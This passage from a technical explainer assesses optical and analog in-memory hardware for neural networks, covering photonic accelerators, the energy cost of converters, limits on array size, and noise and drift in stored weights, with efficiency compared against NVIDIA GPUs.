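The extra colours reuse the weights, but each one needs its own modulators, detectors and converters. The absolute gain is also small while the arrays are small. Meyer and colleagues calculate that a 32-by-32 crossbar with four colours and a 1-gigahertz clock would do 8.2 trillion operations per second, about 0.2% of a B200's 8-bit peak.

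### Where an optical advantage could come from

McMahon lists eleven features of light that a computer might exploit. He thinks bandwidth, parallelism and low loss are the most likely to matter, and that a successful machine will have to combine several features. He rejects the most popular explanation for an optical advantage, that light is fast. Signals in the wires of an ordinary chip already travel at about 20% of the speed of light in a vacuum, and light in a silicon waveguide travels at about 40%. A factor of two, or five in free space, is far too small to explain a large advantage.

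Light has, in theory, 100,000 times the bandwidth of a whole electronic chip, but only roughly 1,000 times that of a single transistor, which switches in about a picosecond. Chips run 10 to 100 times more slowly than their circuits would allow, largely because they would otherwise overheat, so much of the potential gain in speed depends on producing less heat. Getting data into the optical system also limits its speed. If converters and modulators supply numbers at 10 gigahertz, a single stream uses only 0.01% of the bandwidth of a 100-terahertz system.

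Flat photonic chips have far fewer components to run in parallel than electronic chips. They fit at most about a million per square centimetre, while an advanced electronic chip has about ten billion transistors in the same area. McMahon points out that power limits allow only around 3% of the transistors to switch in a given clock cycle, which would reduce this 10,000-fold gap to about 300-fold. One optical component can also do a whole multiplication, which takes a digital circuit many transistors. Using the third dimension could reverse the comparison, since commercial spatial light modulators already have around ten million pixels and light can pass through all of them at once.

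The strongest argument for multiplying matrices with light is that little of the light is lost. A good waveguide loses only about 1.4% of its light per centimetre, and the multiplication happens simply because the light passes through. McMahon's most extreme example is a layer of white paint, which multiplies a vector by a random matrix of more than a million by a million as it scatters light. Nobody can choose the weights in that matrix, but the multiplication takes almost no energy.

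Getting numbers into and out of an optical multiplier takes energy. An $N$-by-$N$ multiplier needs about $N$ input conversions and $N$ output conversions to perform $N^2$ MACs, so each conversion supports 64 MACs when $N = 128$ and 5,000 when $N = 10{,}000$. McMahon estimates that an optical processor has to reach roughly $N = 10{,}000$ before it beats electronics on speed or energy. His estimate draws on his own group's analysis of language models on optical hardware, which found energy savings chiefly at large model and batch sizes, according to Patel and Singh's summary.

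McMahon's preferred near-term design is a free-space machine with $N$ around 10,000 that completes a matrix-vector product every nanosecond. It would do $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second, as many as 44 B200s at their 8-bit peak. He thinks engineers could in principle build it by scaling up existing components, though he warns against underestimating the work. His own group's free-space prototype did over 500,000 multiplications per pass of light, but its inputs and outputs were so slow that electronic processors outperformed it by many orders of magnitude.

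Some of the benefit credited to optics comes from analog addition, which electronic crossbars also do. This matters for the two largest photonic chips built so far, from Lightmatter and Lightelligence, which Meyer and colleagues describe as hybrids that modulate light but sum the results electronically.

### The 2025 Nature papers

Lightmatter's processor is the strongest evidence that optical hardware can run ordinary neural networks. In *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*, Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues (2025) used it to run ResNet (an image classifier), the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. The processor has four photonic cores, each with a 128-by-128 array of weights, stacked with 12-nanometre electronic control chips. Liu, Hua and colleagues, who work at Lightelligence, report that ResNet-18 reached 97.8% of its 32-bit software accuracy on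 CIFAR-10 images without retraining. ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights and the processor holds 65,536, so it must load new weights about 170 times for each pass through the network.

The number format greatly reduces the errors. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* explains that blocks of numbers share a scale factor, as in the 4-bit formats on GPUs. The processor also amplifies the analog sum before digitising it. A gain of four lets the converter capture two more of the smallest bits, at the risk of clipping unusually large sums. Digital circuits then divide the gain out.

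Lightmatter reports 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second for 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. The efficiency is therefore

$$\frac{65.5}{78} \approx 0.84 \text{ TOPS/W}$$

or 0.82 with the optical power included. A B200's 16-bit peak is 2.25 TOPS/W, about 2.7 times higher. The throughput matches what 65,536 weights would give at a round clock rate: 500 megahertz if a MAC counts as two operations, or 1 gigahertz if it counts as one. In the second case the efficiency on the usual count would double to about 1.7 TOPS/W, still below the B200.

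The comparison is not exact. The B200 benefits from a newer manufacturing process, but its 1,000 watts include high-bandwidth memory. Lightmatter's 16-bit label describes the block format, while the optical core works on fixed-point numbers of limited precision. If the B200's 8-bit peak of 4.5 TOPS/W is the better match, the gap is more than fivefold. Some of the optical processor's electrical power goes to dedicated circuits that stabilise each of about a million photonic elements.

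Size is a bigger obstacle. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, gives the dimensions of each core as 14 by 24.96 millimetres. That is 47 weights per square millimetre, compared with about 29,000 on IBM's 64-core phase-change chip. An 8,192-by-8,192 layer would fill 4,096 of these cores, or 1,024 processors. Lightmatter's engineers think a single die could reach 512 by 512, which would cut the number of cores to 256.

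Lightelligence's PACE (Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine) has a different purpose. In *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*, Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025) used its 64-by-64 array and more than 16,000 photonic components to solve Ising problems. In an Ising problem, each of many linked variables takes one of two values, and the aim is to make the total penalty from all the links as low as possible. Many scheduling and routing problems have this form.

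The chip starts with a guess, a vector of 64 bits, and encodes each bit as light or dark. The array multiplies the vector by the weights, detectors read the result, and electronic circuits compare each element with a threshold to produce 64 new bits. The chip feeds these back through the array and repeats the process until the answer settles. It also adds a controlled amount of noise, which stops it from getting stuck on a poor answer.

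One PACE cycle takes as little as 3 nanoseconds. The optical part takes 150 picoseconds, according to Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine*, so electronics account for about 95% of the delay. Dumé reports that PACE solves an Ising problem in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. Only one cycle fits in that time, so the figure probably refers to a single step of the solution.

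The speed advantage is plausible for this kind of problem because each cycle has to wait for the previous one, so a GPU's parallelism helps little. But PACE has no advantage in throughput, since even with a new vector every nanosecond it would do 8.2 trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of a B200's rate. Lightelligence has since introduced Tianshu, a card with a 128-by-128 array, and reports shorter delays than commercial GPUs on specific algorithms.

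Microsoft's analog optical computer also works in a loop, but it keeps the signals analog throughout. After the detectors add up the light, analog circuits apply the nonlinear function and drive the microLEDs for the next pass. Each pass takes about 20 nanoseconds. The machine converts the answer to digital form only when the answer stops changing, so many multiplications need only one conversion. The loop also tends to correct small errors, because it keeps returning the signals towards the same final state.

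The hardware that Kalinin and colleagues tested has 16 microLEDs, 16 detectors and 256 weights. It classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images, and its answers matched those of a digital simulation of the hardware 99.8% of the time. The group reached 4,096 weights by running 16 small networks one after another. The machine also fitted simple curves, and it solved optimisation problems with up to 64 variables by splitting them into parts.

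In the 256-weight network, however, a digital layer first reduced each image from 784 numbers to 16. That layer had 12,544 weights and a second digital layer, at the output, had 160, so the optical part held about 2% of the total. The answers should settle in about 180 nanoseconds, but the group sampled them for 6.4 microseconds to average out noise.

The headline efficiency of 500 TOPS/W belongs to a machine that nobody has built. It assumes 100 million weights, 2-gigahertz components and 800 watts. Several steps separate it from the prototype:

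- The matrix would have to be about 390,000 times larger.
- Each weight would use one pixel of the modulator panel, whereas the prototype uses 120.
- The microLEDs, which now have a bandwidth of 200 megahertz, would have to be ten times faster.
- The power estimate is for 25 optical modules. The paper's own scaling plan needs 50 for this many weights, unless one module can handle both positive and negative values.

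Kalinin and colleagues compare the projection with 4.5 TOPS/W for current GPUs, which matches the B200's dense 8-bit peak, so the claimed 100-fold gain uses a fair digital baseline. The gain also depends on using equilibrium models, which apply the same weights repeatedly until their output settles. Ordinary language models pass each token through a series of different layers, so they would make much less use of the loop.

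### Laboratory results from 2026

Research groups have since run parts of small language models on optical arrays much smaller than Lightmatter's. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes ZEN-2, a chip from Shanghai. In Texas, Ning and colleagues built DUET to multiply two changing matrices. The table compares ZEN-2 and DUET with the Heidelberg crossbar.

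| Hardware | Optical array | Largest network | Result | TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZEN-2 | 16 × 16 | BERT-mini, about 3.1 million weights in its main layers | 90.5% of news articles sorted correctly, against 93.0% in software | Modelled only |
| DUET | Cells that multiply four pairs of numbers | Language model with 25.8 million weights, attention products only | Text stays on topic but drifts and has grammatical errors | 4.60–9.52, projected, with converters and amplifiers |
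| Heidelberg crossbar | 9 × 3 | Image classifier with about 212,000 weights | 72.0% on 400 CIFAR-10 images | 0.022, from projected total power |

ZEN-2 uses lithium niobate, a crystal whose optical properties respond to voltage very quickly and without heating. It encodes each signed input in two colours of light, one for the positive part and one for the negative part, and both pass through the same weights. The chip can hold 256 weights at a time, so it has to process BERT-mini's main layers as 12,288 tiles, one after another. Digital circuits handle the steps between multiplications. Accuracy fell by only five articles out of 200, which is encouraging for such a small array.

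The quoted speed of 51.2 trillion operations per second comes from the modulators' measured bandwidth of 50 gigahertz, not from running BERT-mini at that rate. The figure probably also counts each colour separately. One signed multiplication needs both colours, so on the usual count a 16-by-16 array processing 50 billion vectors per second does 25.6 trillion operations per second, half the quoted figure.

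DUET deals with attention, which most optical designs handle badly because neither matrix stays still. Each cell uses the identity

$$(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2 = 4ab$$

A heater shifts the phase of light in proportion to the square of the voltage across it. The cell drives one interferometer with $a+b$ and another with $a-b$, then subtracts their outputs to get the product of $a$ and $b$. Heaters along the same arm add their phase shifts, summing several products before the light reaches a detector.

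Heaters are slow, so the prototype accepts only 12,500 sets of numbers per second. The efficiency figures assume modulators that run at tens of gigahertz, around a million times faster. Such modulators do not follow an exact square law, so using them would take twice as many measurements or twice as much hardware. The higher efficiency figure, 9.52 TOPS/W, applies when one matrix stays fixed, and the lower one when both change. DUET's measured precision is only about five bits. Even if the projection is correct, DUET would only roughly match the efficiency of a digital chip already on sale, the B200, which has peak ratings of 9 TOPS/W at 4 bits and 4.5 at 8 bits.

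The Heidelberg system has the lowest efficiency figure, perhaps because its total includes the converters and amplifiers of a very small array. Meyer and colleagues estimate that it uses 2.5 watts for 27 billion MACs per second, or 0.022 TOPS/W. They compare this with 5.65 TOPS/W for an NVIDIA H200, but that figure assumes sparsity. The dense figure is half as high, which is still about 130 times the Heidelberg system's efficiency. Larger arrays should narrow the gap, because each conversion would serve more MACs.

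*LightIN*, a programmable chip that can also route and encrypt data, is more efficient with a 4-by-4 mesh. It reportedly uses 1.875 picojoules per MAC, equivalent to 1.07 TOPS/W.

Other groups are trying to keep the signal optical from one layer to the next. *Demonstrating completeness in optical neural computing* describes Wu and colleagues' 17-square-millimetre chip, which has 64 optical inputs and four layers. Between layers, the current from a detector directly drives a microring modulator, which supplies both the nonlinear function and enough gain for the next layer. Sun, Zhu and Azaña (2026), in *Programmable photonic neural engine with all-optical nonlinear activation and 40,000 connections*, send signals round a loop so that many artificial neurons can share the same components. Their largest network had one layer and 40,000 connections. Both approaches could remove conversions, but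 they have so far been demonstrated only in networks thousands of times smaller than a modest language model.

Some reviews are much more optimistic. *What is next for LLMs* concludes that the most advanced photonic systems already beat electronic ones by orders of magnitude in energy efficiency and computing density. But it lists NVIDIA's GPU at only 0.63 TOPS/W, about a seventh of a B200's 8-bit peak. Even compared with that outdated figure, Lightmatter's complete processor would be only about a third more efficient.

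## The cost of converting between digital and analog signals

The converters at the edges of electronic crossbars and optical multipliers often use more energy than the multiplication itself. An array therefore saves energy only if each conversion serves many multiply-accumulate operations, and most of the large efficiency claims for analog hardware depend on the array's size.

### From numbers to voltages and back

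A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns a number into a voltage. A 3-bit DAC with a range of 0.8 volts has eight levels, 0.1 volts apart, so it turns the number 5 into 0.5 volts.

Analog-to-digital conversion is harder, because the voltage an ADC receives can lie anywhere in the range. In-memory chips commonly use a successive-approximation ADC, which repeatedly halves the range. Suppose the range is 0 to 0.8 and the voltage is 0.53. The ADC first compares the voltage with 0.4 and finds it higher, so the first bit is 1. The voltage is below 0.6, so the second bit is 0, and above 0.5, so the third is 1. The output is 101, which is binary for 5. Each further bit takes one more comparison and halves the uncertainty.

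The energy needed for an analog-to-digital conversion rises faster than the number of comparisons, because each extra bit doubles the number of levels the circuit must distinguish. *Optical Transformers* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models on optical hardware, uses a figure of 24.8 femtojoules per level from a published 14-nanometre analog-to-digital converter. At that rate, a 7-bit conversion, with 128 levels, takes 3.2 picojoules, and an eighth bit would double that.

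Kavishwar and Shanbhag (2025) point out in *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* that at higher precision, where random electrical noise sets the limit, the energy quadruples with each extra bit. Halving the noise voltage requires a capacitor four times as large, which takes four times as much energy to charge. Three extra bits then multiply the energy by 64, instead of the 8 that doubling with each bit would give.

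Some simulations assume that ADC energy rises much more slowly with resolution. De Lima and colleagues report that going from 8-bit to 3-bit ADCs cuts energy by a factor of 2.67. That is 8 divided by 3, so their model seems to make energy proportional to the number of comparisons, one per bit. If energy doubled with each bit, the same change would cut ADC energy by a factor of 32.

### How much of a chip the converters take up

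Kavishwar and Shanbhag find that analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) take up to 60% of the energy in state-of-the-art analog in-memory chips. De Lima and colleagues, citing a 2022 study of accelerators built from memristor (resistive) crossbars, give the same upper figure for energy and add that ADCs take nearly 80% of the area. These are maximum figures, so a typical design may be well below them. Even at 60%, ADCs that used no energy would cut a chip's energy use by at most a factor of 2.5.

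Columns often share an ADC because of the area each one takes up, but sharing slows the readout. In de Lima and colleagues' model, a 256-by-256 phase-change array finishes its multiplication in 100 nanoseconds. One 8-bit ADC needs 0.83 nanoseconds per column, so reading all 256 columns takes 213 nanoseconds, over twice as long as the multiplication.

*SMART-AIMC* (Chen, Stouraiti and Verma, 2026) models a complete 28-nanometre accelerator with SRAM-capacitor arrays, memory and wiring. Raising every ADC from 9 to 12 bits lowers the efficiency of the layers that run on the arrays from 25.1 to 15.7 TOPS/W, so each operation uses 60% more energy. The increase is much smaller than 8-fold or 64-fold because the energy used by the rest of the system doesn't change.

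### Spreading conversions over a matrix

Suppose a chip multiplies an $n$-by-$d$ matrix of activations, with one row per token, by a $d$-by-$k$ matrix of weights. It loads $nd + dk$ numbers, detects $nk$ results and performs $ndk$ MACs. Anderson and colleagues write the total energy as

$$E = (nd + dk)\,E_{load} + nk\,E_{det} + ndk\,E_{MAC}$$

Loading covers reading a number from memory and converting it to an analog signal. Detection covers amplifying the result, digitising it and writing it back. Dividing by $ndk$ gives the energy per MAC:

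$$\frac{E}{ndk} = E_{load}\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{n}\right) + \frac{E_{det}}{d} + E_{MAC}$$

Each activation contributes to $k$ outputs, each weight applies to $n$ tokens, and each detection covers $d$ products. If all three dimensions equal $N$, and loading and detection each take 1 picojoule, conversion takes $3/N$ picojoules per MAC, or 23 femtojoules at $N = 128$ and 0.7 at $N = 4{,}096$. A B200 takes 444 femtojoules per 8-bit MAC at its peak rating, so the apparent gains are 19-fold and about 600-fold, before counting the energy of the analog multiplication.

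If the weights stay in place, loading them takes no further energy, and the remaining energy is $2/N$ picojoules per MAC. If the weights have to be reloaded and the chip processes one token at a time, then $n = 1$ and loading the weights alone takes 1 picojoule per MAC, however large the matrix is.

One picojoule is also optimistic. The components that Anderson and colleagues list use a total of about 12.4 picojoules to load a number and 8.0 to detect one. The table compares the assumptions.

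| Array size | 1 pJ each, weights loaded | 1 pJ each, weights in place | *Optical Transformers* costs, weights in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 23 fJ/MAC | 16 fJ/MAC | 159 fJ/MAC |
| 512 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 40 |
| 4,096 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.0 |

### Why real arrays stay small

Language models have matrices with dimensions of 4,096 and larger, but hardly any arrays are that big. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* cites fabricated crossbars of 256 by 256 and lists wire resistance, stray currents and ADC overhead as the limits on their size. Wire resistance and stray currents affect SRAM-capacitor arrays less, but the ADC still limits their height. Chen and colleagues simulated the language model LLaMA-2-7B on arrays of different heights, with about a sixth of the conversions at 12 bits and the rest at 9. The digital 8-bit version had a perplexity of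 5.47, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Rows per array | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 128 | 5.73 |
| 256 | 6.07 |
| 512 | 7.01 |
| 1,024 | 12.06 |
| 2,048 | 344 |
| 4,096 | 11,006 |

Width hardly mattered. Going from 8 to 1,024 outputs per array kept the perplexity between 7.00 and 7.08.

Higher-resolution ADCs would restore the accuracy of the tall arrays, but they would cancel much of the energy saving. Quadrupling the rows halves the share of the range that typical sums fill, so the ADC needs one more bit for the same accuracy. If that bit quadruples the energy of a conversion, the energy per MAC stays the same, because each conversion now covers four times as many products. If the bit only doubles the conversion energy, the energy per MAC halves. Taller arrays therefore save energy only while the ADC's resolution is low enough to stay below the noise limit.

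Loss of light limits the size of optical arrays. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir, 2026) estimates that each interferometer stage loses 0.2 to 0.5 decibels and that sharing one input among 16 elements loses 12 decibels. The rest of a 16-by-16 mesh loses another 6.5, for a total of 18.5 decibels, so only 1.4% of the light gets through. That is about as much loss as a system without on-chip amplifiers can tolerate. The paper settles on 4-by-4 units and cites a ceiling of some tens of elements per side. That ceiling is too strict as a general rule, since Lightelligence has built a 64-by-64 array and Lightmatter a 128-by-128 one, although those chips add up their results electronically.

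The usual answer is tiling, which multiplies the conversions. On 128-by-128 arrays, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs 32 detections for every output, one for each partial sum, and each input has to enter 32 arrays. If each conversion takes 1 picojoule and the weights are loaded once for 4,096 tokens, each MAC would take 7.8 femtojoules for inputs, 7.8 for outputs and 0.2 for weights. The total of about 16 femtojoules is 22 times that of a single 4,096-by-4,096 array. With tiling, the conversion energy per MAC depends mainly on the size of the array and hardly at all on the size of the layer.

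Bit-slicing further increases the number of conversions per MAC. Chen and colleagues' arrays have 512 rows, but with 4-bit slices each output takes four conversions, so each conversion covers only 128 full MACs.

A chip with too few arrays to hold the whole matrix has to process it in chunks, loading new weights for each one. It needs a large batch so that each set of weights is used many times before it is replaced, and it has to send in the inputs again for every chunk. Optical hardware also wastes energy because the laser usually stays on while the arrays wait for data. Jahannia and colleagues note that an optical system busy half the time draws about as much laser power as a fully busy one but takes twice as long to do the same work. In their simulations of image and game-playing networks, arranging the 4-by-4 units in a square instead of a long row raised utilisation up to sixfold.

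### *Optical Transformers* and the case for very large arrays

Optical computing can in principle avoid part of this problem. Once a number is encoded in a beam of light, lenses can copy it to thousands of places without charging any wires, so the energy needed to load it stays the same as the number of MACs grows. Anderson, McMahon and colleagues used this argument to project energy savings of more than 100-fold for the largest language models of 2023 and more than 8,000-fold for hypothetical models with four quadrillion weights.

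Their experiment was much smaller. They trained a language model with 124 million weights and sampled about 10,000 dot products (each a sum that gives one output) from its first and last layers. The apparatus computed the dot products one at a time. The display from a 2016 Google Pixel phone showed the inputs, a spatial light modulator dimmed each patch of light according to its weight, and a camera recorded the products. A computer then added up the products.

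The group never ran a complete layer on the apparatus. For dot products in the feed-forward layers, which have up to 3,072 terms, they used only the 400 largest weights. They used plenty of light and averaged repeated exposures to remove random noise, so the experiment measured only the hardware's fixed errors, such as misalignment and light leaking between pixels.

The other results all came from simulations. The group put the measured errors into models with the same overall design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and perplexity stayed within one point of the error-free result unless the errors were very large. The outputs need more precise converters than the inputs. With 5-bit inputs and 7-bit outputs, the prediction error was almost unchanged (3.007 against 3.006), but with 5-bit outputs it rose to 3.397.

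A second set of simulations included photon noise but no other errors, and covered models with 15 million to 416 million weights. The light needed per MAC was inversely proportional to the model's width, so each dot product needed about the same total light regardless of its length.

The projections combine these results with a design that nobody has built. The design keeps all the weights in place, takes in new inputs 10 billion times a second and uses 10-million-pixel modulators. Running MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion weights, it would use about 1/140 as much energy as an NVIDIA A100. Anderson and colleagues assume that the A100 uses 300 femtojoules per MAC.

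### Checking the projection against present hardware

The digital baseline of 300 femtojoules per MAC assumed for the A100 has held up well and was, if anything, too low. A B200 uses 444 femtojoules per MAC at its 8-bit peak and 222 at its 4-bit peak, and the 8-bit multiplication measured by Liu and colleagues works out to 734.

Anderson and colleagues expect digital chips to become 10 times more efficient every seven years and allow ten years for developing the optical hardware. At that rate, digital chips would become 27 times more efficient over those ten years, shrinking a 100-fold optical advantage to about 4-fold. They still expect an advantage of several orders of magnitude, partly because better converters and memory would help optical hardware too. Without such improvements, only the advantage projected for quadrillion-weight models is large enough to remain at several orders of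 magnitude.

Each of the converter energy figures is plausible. Loading takes 12.4 picojoules, of which a 5-bit DAC running at 10 gigahertz uses 10 and reading memory uses 2.4. The modulator uses almost nothing. Detection takes 3.2 picojoules for the ADC, 2.4 for an amplifier and 2.4 for writing to memory. At these speeds the DAC uses by far the most energy, whereas the ADC is the main concern in papers on electronic arrays. With weights in place, the formula gives 2.0 femtojoules per MAC at size 10,000, about 147 times less than the 300 femtojoules used for comparison, so the claimed 100-fold reduction follows from the assumptions.

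The problem is that a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix has 100 million weights, about 6,100 times as many as one of Lightmatter's 128-by-128 cores. At size 128, the same energy per conversion works out to 159 femtojoules per MAC. A B200 uses 2.8 times as much at 8 bits and 1.4 times as much at 4 bits. Lightmatter's complete processor uses about 2,400 femtojoules per MAC, or 1,200 if its operations are counted differently, so a working system uses a lot of energy that the formula leaves out.

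Moving data in and out of such a machine would also be difficult. It would take in ten thousand 8-bit numbers every 0.1 nanoseconds, or 100 terabytes per second, which is over 12 times a B200's memory bandwidth, and it would output data at the same rate. Anderson and colleagues assume that activations sit in SRAM, which uses less energy, but the wiring for this traffic would still be a major design problem.

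Keeping every weight of MT-NLG in place would take 53,000 modulators of 10 million pixels each. At the paper's figure of 2 watts per modulator, they would draw about 106 kilowatts even with no inputs. This adds little energy per MAC only if all the modulators stay busy.

The paper also seems to understate this energy use. Two watts spread over 10 million pixels, each doing 10 billion MACs per second, comes to 0.02 femtojoules per MAC, but the paper lists 0.002. Using the higher figure would hardly affect the 100-fold projection, but it would reduce the projection for quadrillion-weight models from about 8,500-fold to below 6,000-fold.

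The optical energy is the most robust part of the estimate. The simulated scaling rule implies that a model as wide as MT-NLG needs about 14 photons per MAC, or roughly 0.002 femtojoules. Even if 99% of the light were lost, the optical energy would be only about 0.2 femtojoules per MAC.

Anderson and colleagues also give a figure of more than 100,000-fold, which assumes lower-energy memory, converters twice as efficient and 4-bit models. They acknowledge that this figure compares a future 4-bit optical machine with an A100 working at 16 bits.

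### Making conversions cheaper

Since nobody can yet build arrays of size 10,000, engineers in most practical work try to use coarser converters. One way is to match the ADC to the range where most sums fall. For example, a dot product of 256 pairs of bits, where each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, can be anything from 0 to 256. But it averages 64 with a standard deviation of about 7, so nearly all results lie between 36 and 92. An ADC that covers the full range uses most of its levels for sums that almost never occur.

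Kavishwar and Shanbhag's algorithm, CACTUS, narrows the range and, because these sums are whole numbers, places the ADC's thresholds halfway between possible results, so that rounding removes small amounts of noise. In a model of a 28-nanometre SRAM array, it needed 3 fewer bits than earlier methods for the 256-pair dot product and still cut the error power to about a quarter. Saving 3 bits could make the ADC 8 to 64 times more efficient, depending on which scaling rule applies. Placing the thresholds this way works best when the gap between neighbouring sums is much larger than the noise, as it can be for products of single bits.

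When they simulate SMART-AIMC, Chen and colleagues rule out narrowing the range in the analog circuit because, they argue, it amplifies noise and causes distortion that varies unpredictably with manufacturing, voltage and temperature. It is safer to limit the numbers digitally before they enter the array. *IMC-CLINIC*, their earlier paper, does this by capping extreme weights and activations. If the caps halve both ranges, the remaining values can use the full input scale, and the same ADC error has only a quarter of the effect on the final result. Caps that are too tight distort the large values, so the method balances this distortion against the ADC error. With 9-bit ADCs, it raised average accuracy by 6.5 to 11.5 percentage points compared with a standard search for the best caps.

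SMART-AIMC instead uses precise conversions only where they matter. A successive-approximation ADC can stop early, so the same circuit can work at 9 or 12 bits. The method estimates how much an error in each output would hurt the model's predictions, then groups the most sensitive outputs in arrays set to 12 bits. Finding the settings for LLaMA-2-7B takes 75 seconds on one A100. The results below are for the linear projections, the layers that multiply activations by fixed weights.

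| LLaMA-2-7B, simulated | TOPS/W | Gain | Perplexity | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, 8-bit | 2.42 | 1 | 5.47 | 66.6% |
| 80% of conversions at 12 bits | 16.93 | 7.0 | 5.57 | 65.8% |
| About a sixth at 12 bits | 22.82 | 9.4 | 7.01 | 59.9% |

Chen and colleagues put the gain at 7- to 10-fold, but accuracy stays close to digital only at the lower end of that range. At the setting that saves more energy, LLaMA-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 52.4%, and a large image classifier's fell from 83.4% to 2.3%. Adding a 10-bit option looks promising, since it lowered LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity from 7.01 to 5.83 with the same ADC energy.

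The digital baseline is a model of 28-nanometre circuits with the same memory traffic, which isolates the benefit of analog arithmetic but doesn't represent a commercial chip. The accurate setting would be 3.8 times more efficient than a B200 at its 8-bit peak of 4.5 TOPS/W, despite using an older process. The figures exclude attention, and the paper's energy estimates imply that including it would cut the 7-fold gain to about 3.8-fold.

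Hardware could also convert less often. IBM's speech chip can pass results between arrays as pulse lengths, and Microsoft's optical computer runs about nine passes through its loop before the answer settles and needs converting. For language models, the most natural place for a longer analog chain is the feed-forward block, which usually expands its input to four times the width and then shrinks it again. Converting before and after both multiplications takes ten conversions per input channel (one in, four out, four in and one out). Keeping the wide middle part analog would reduce that to two.

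But the analog circuits would have to apply the nonlinear function and, in models like LLaMA, also multiply two sets of activations. If the layer spans several arrays, the circuits would have to add its partial sums in analog form, and errors from the first multiplication would carry into the second. Chains that extend beyond the feed-forward block soon reach normalisation and attention's softmax, which Anderson and colleagues leave to digital circuits.

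Another option is to change the model. Anderson and colleagues estimate that a GPT-3 with all its weights in a single, extremely wide layer would use about 20 times less energy on optical hardware than the usual 96-layer design. They did not test how well such a model would predict text.

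## Noise, drift and numerical precision

A higher-resolution converter helps only if the signal it measures is accurate. The weights stored in an analog machine are slightly wrong and change over time, and every reading contains random noise. IBM's 64-core chip stores weights with only three to four bits of precision, and few analog machines of any kind exceed ten bits. Designers therefore train networks to tolerate errors, correct the errors digitally, or use extra time and hardware to reduce them.

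### Errors in the stored weights

Programming error is the difference between a cell's intended conductance and its conductance after writing. IBM's chip stops adjusting a cell once it reads within 5 units of its target. The largest weight is 80 units if one device stores it and 160 if two devices share it, so the tolerance is about 6% of the range with one device and 3% with two. Le Gallo and colleagues compared the chip's results with exact ones and found that, with one device per weight, inaccurate weights caused nearly all of the error. The results were about as accurate as a digital multiplication with 3-bit weights. Using two devices per weight raised the accuracy to between 3 and 4 bits.

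For resistive cells, which vary more, *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* gives a typical spread in resistance of 5–30%. Repeatedly reading and adjusting each cell removes much of this spread.

A cell's conductance also fluctuates after writing. This read noise is mostly 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones, so averaging over a longer read reduces it less than it would reduce white noise.

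Drift is a slower, one-way change. In phase-change memory the glassy material gradually settles and conducts less, following a power law:

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

Here $G(t_0)$ is the conductance at time $t_0$ after writing and $\nu$ is the drift exponent. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, describe a new IBM cell with a median exponent of 0.006. A month is about 2.6 million seconds, so a cell first measured one second after writing keeps

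$$(2.6 \times 10^6)^{-0.006} \approx 0.915$$

of its conductance, a loss of 8.5%. With an exponent of 0.1, which is typical of the glassy state in older cells, the loss would be 77%. Most of the change comes early, because every tenfold increase in time has the same proportional effect (1.4% for the new cell).

A chip can compensate for average drift by multiplying its outputs by a correction factor. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) describes how to find that factor by periodically reading the total current of some columns at a fixed voltage. This would be enough if every cell drifted equally, but exponents differ from cell to cell. If two of the new cells have exponents of 0.004 and 0.008, correcting for the average loss after a month leaves the first about 3% too high and the second about 3% too low.

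Drift in resistive memory is harder to correct this way. *VeRA+* (2026), which proposes small digital corrections for it, uses a statistical model in which the average change in conductance grows with the logarithm of time. If the logarithm is natural, cells shift by an average of 1.3 microsiemens in a month, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Because the spread is almost as large as the average shift, a single correction factor would fix only part of the error.

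A change in temperature alters every weight at once, because the conductance of the glass rises exponentially with temperature, at a rate that depends on its activation energy. Syed and colleagues measured an activation energy of 0.29 electronvolts, so warming the glass from 25 to 35 °C raises its conductance by 44%. In their cell, a thin conducting film beside the glass carries most of the reading current, which lowers the effective activation energy to about 0.10 electronvolts and the increase in conductance to 13%. The film also reduces drift and read noise.

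In measurements on a 10-by-8 array of cells, the new design multiplied with more than 5 effective bits (the equivalent digital precision), compared with the usual 3 to 4. However, a core on IBM's 64-core chip has 65,536 weights, and larger arrays have longer wires, which add errors.

### Voltage drop, thermal noise and detuned rings

Wires have resistance, so cells far from the driver receive less voltage, and the loss grows quickly with the length of the row. Suppose each cell has a conductance of 5 microsiemens and each stretch of wire between cells has a resistance of 1 ohm. If all the columns are at zero volts, the last cell in a row of 128 receives 4% less voltage than the driver supplies. The shortfall is 14% in a row of 256 and 42% in a row of 512. Lower conductances reduce the problem, which is one reason Syed and colleagues aimed for values below 50 microsiemens. A fixed correction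 removes only part of the error, because the loss along the column wires depends on which inputs are active.

Thermal noise comes from the random motion of electrons. On a capacitor $C$ at absolute temperature $T$ it has a typical size of

$$v = \sqrt{kT/C}$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature a 1-femtofarad capacitor has about 2 millivolts of noise. An SRAM-capacitor column with 256 such capacitors has only 0.13 millivolts, because the total capacitance is 256 times larger. If the range is 0.8 volts, one step is 3.1 millivolts at 8 bits and 0.2 millivolts at 12 bits. Thermal noise is therefore negligible at 8 bits but close to the size of a step at 12.

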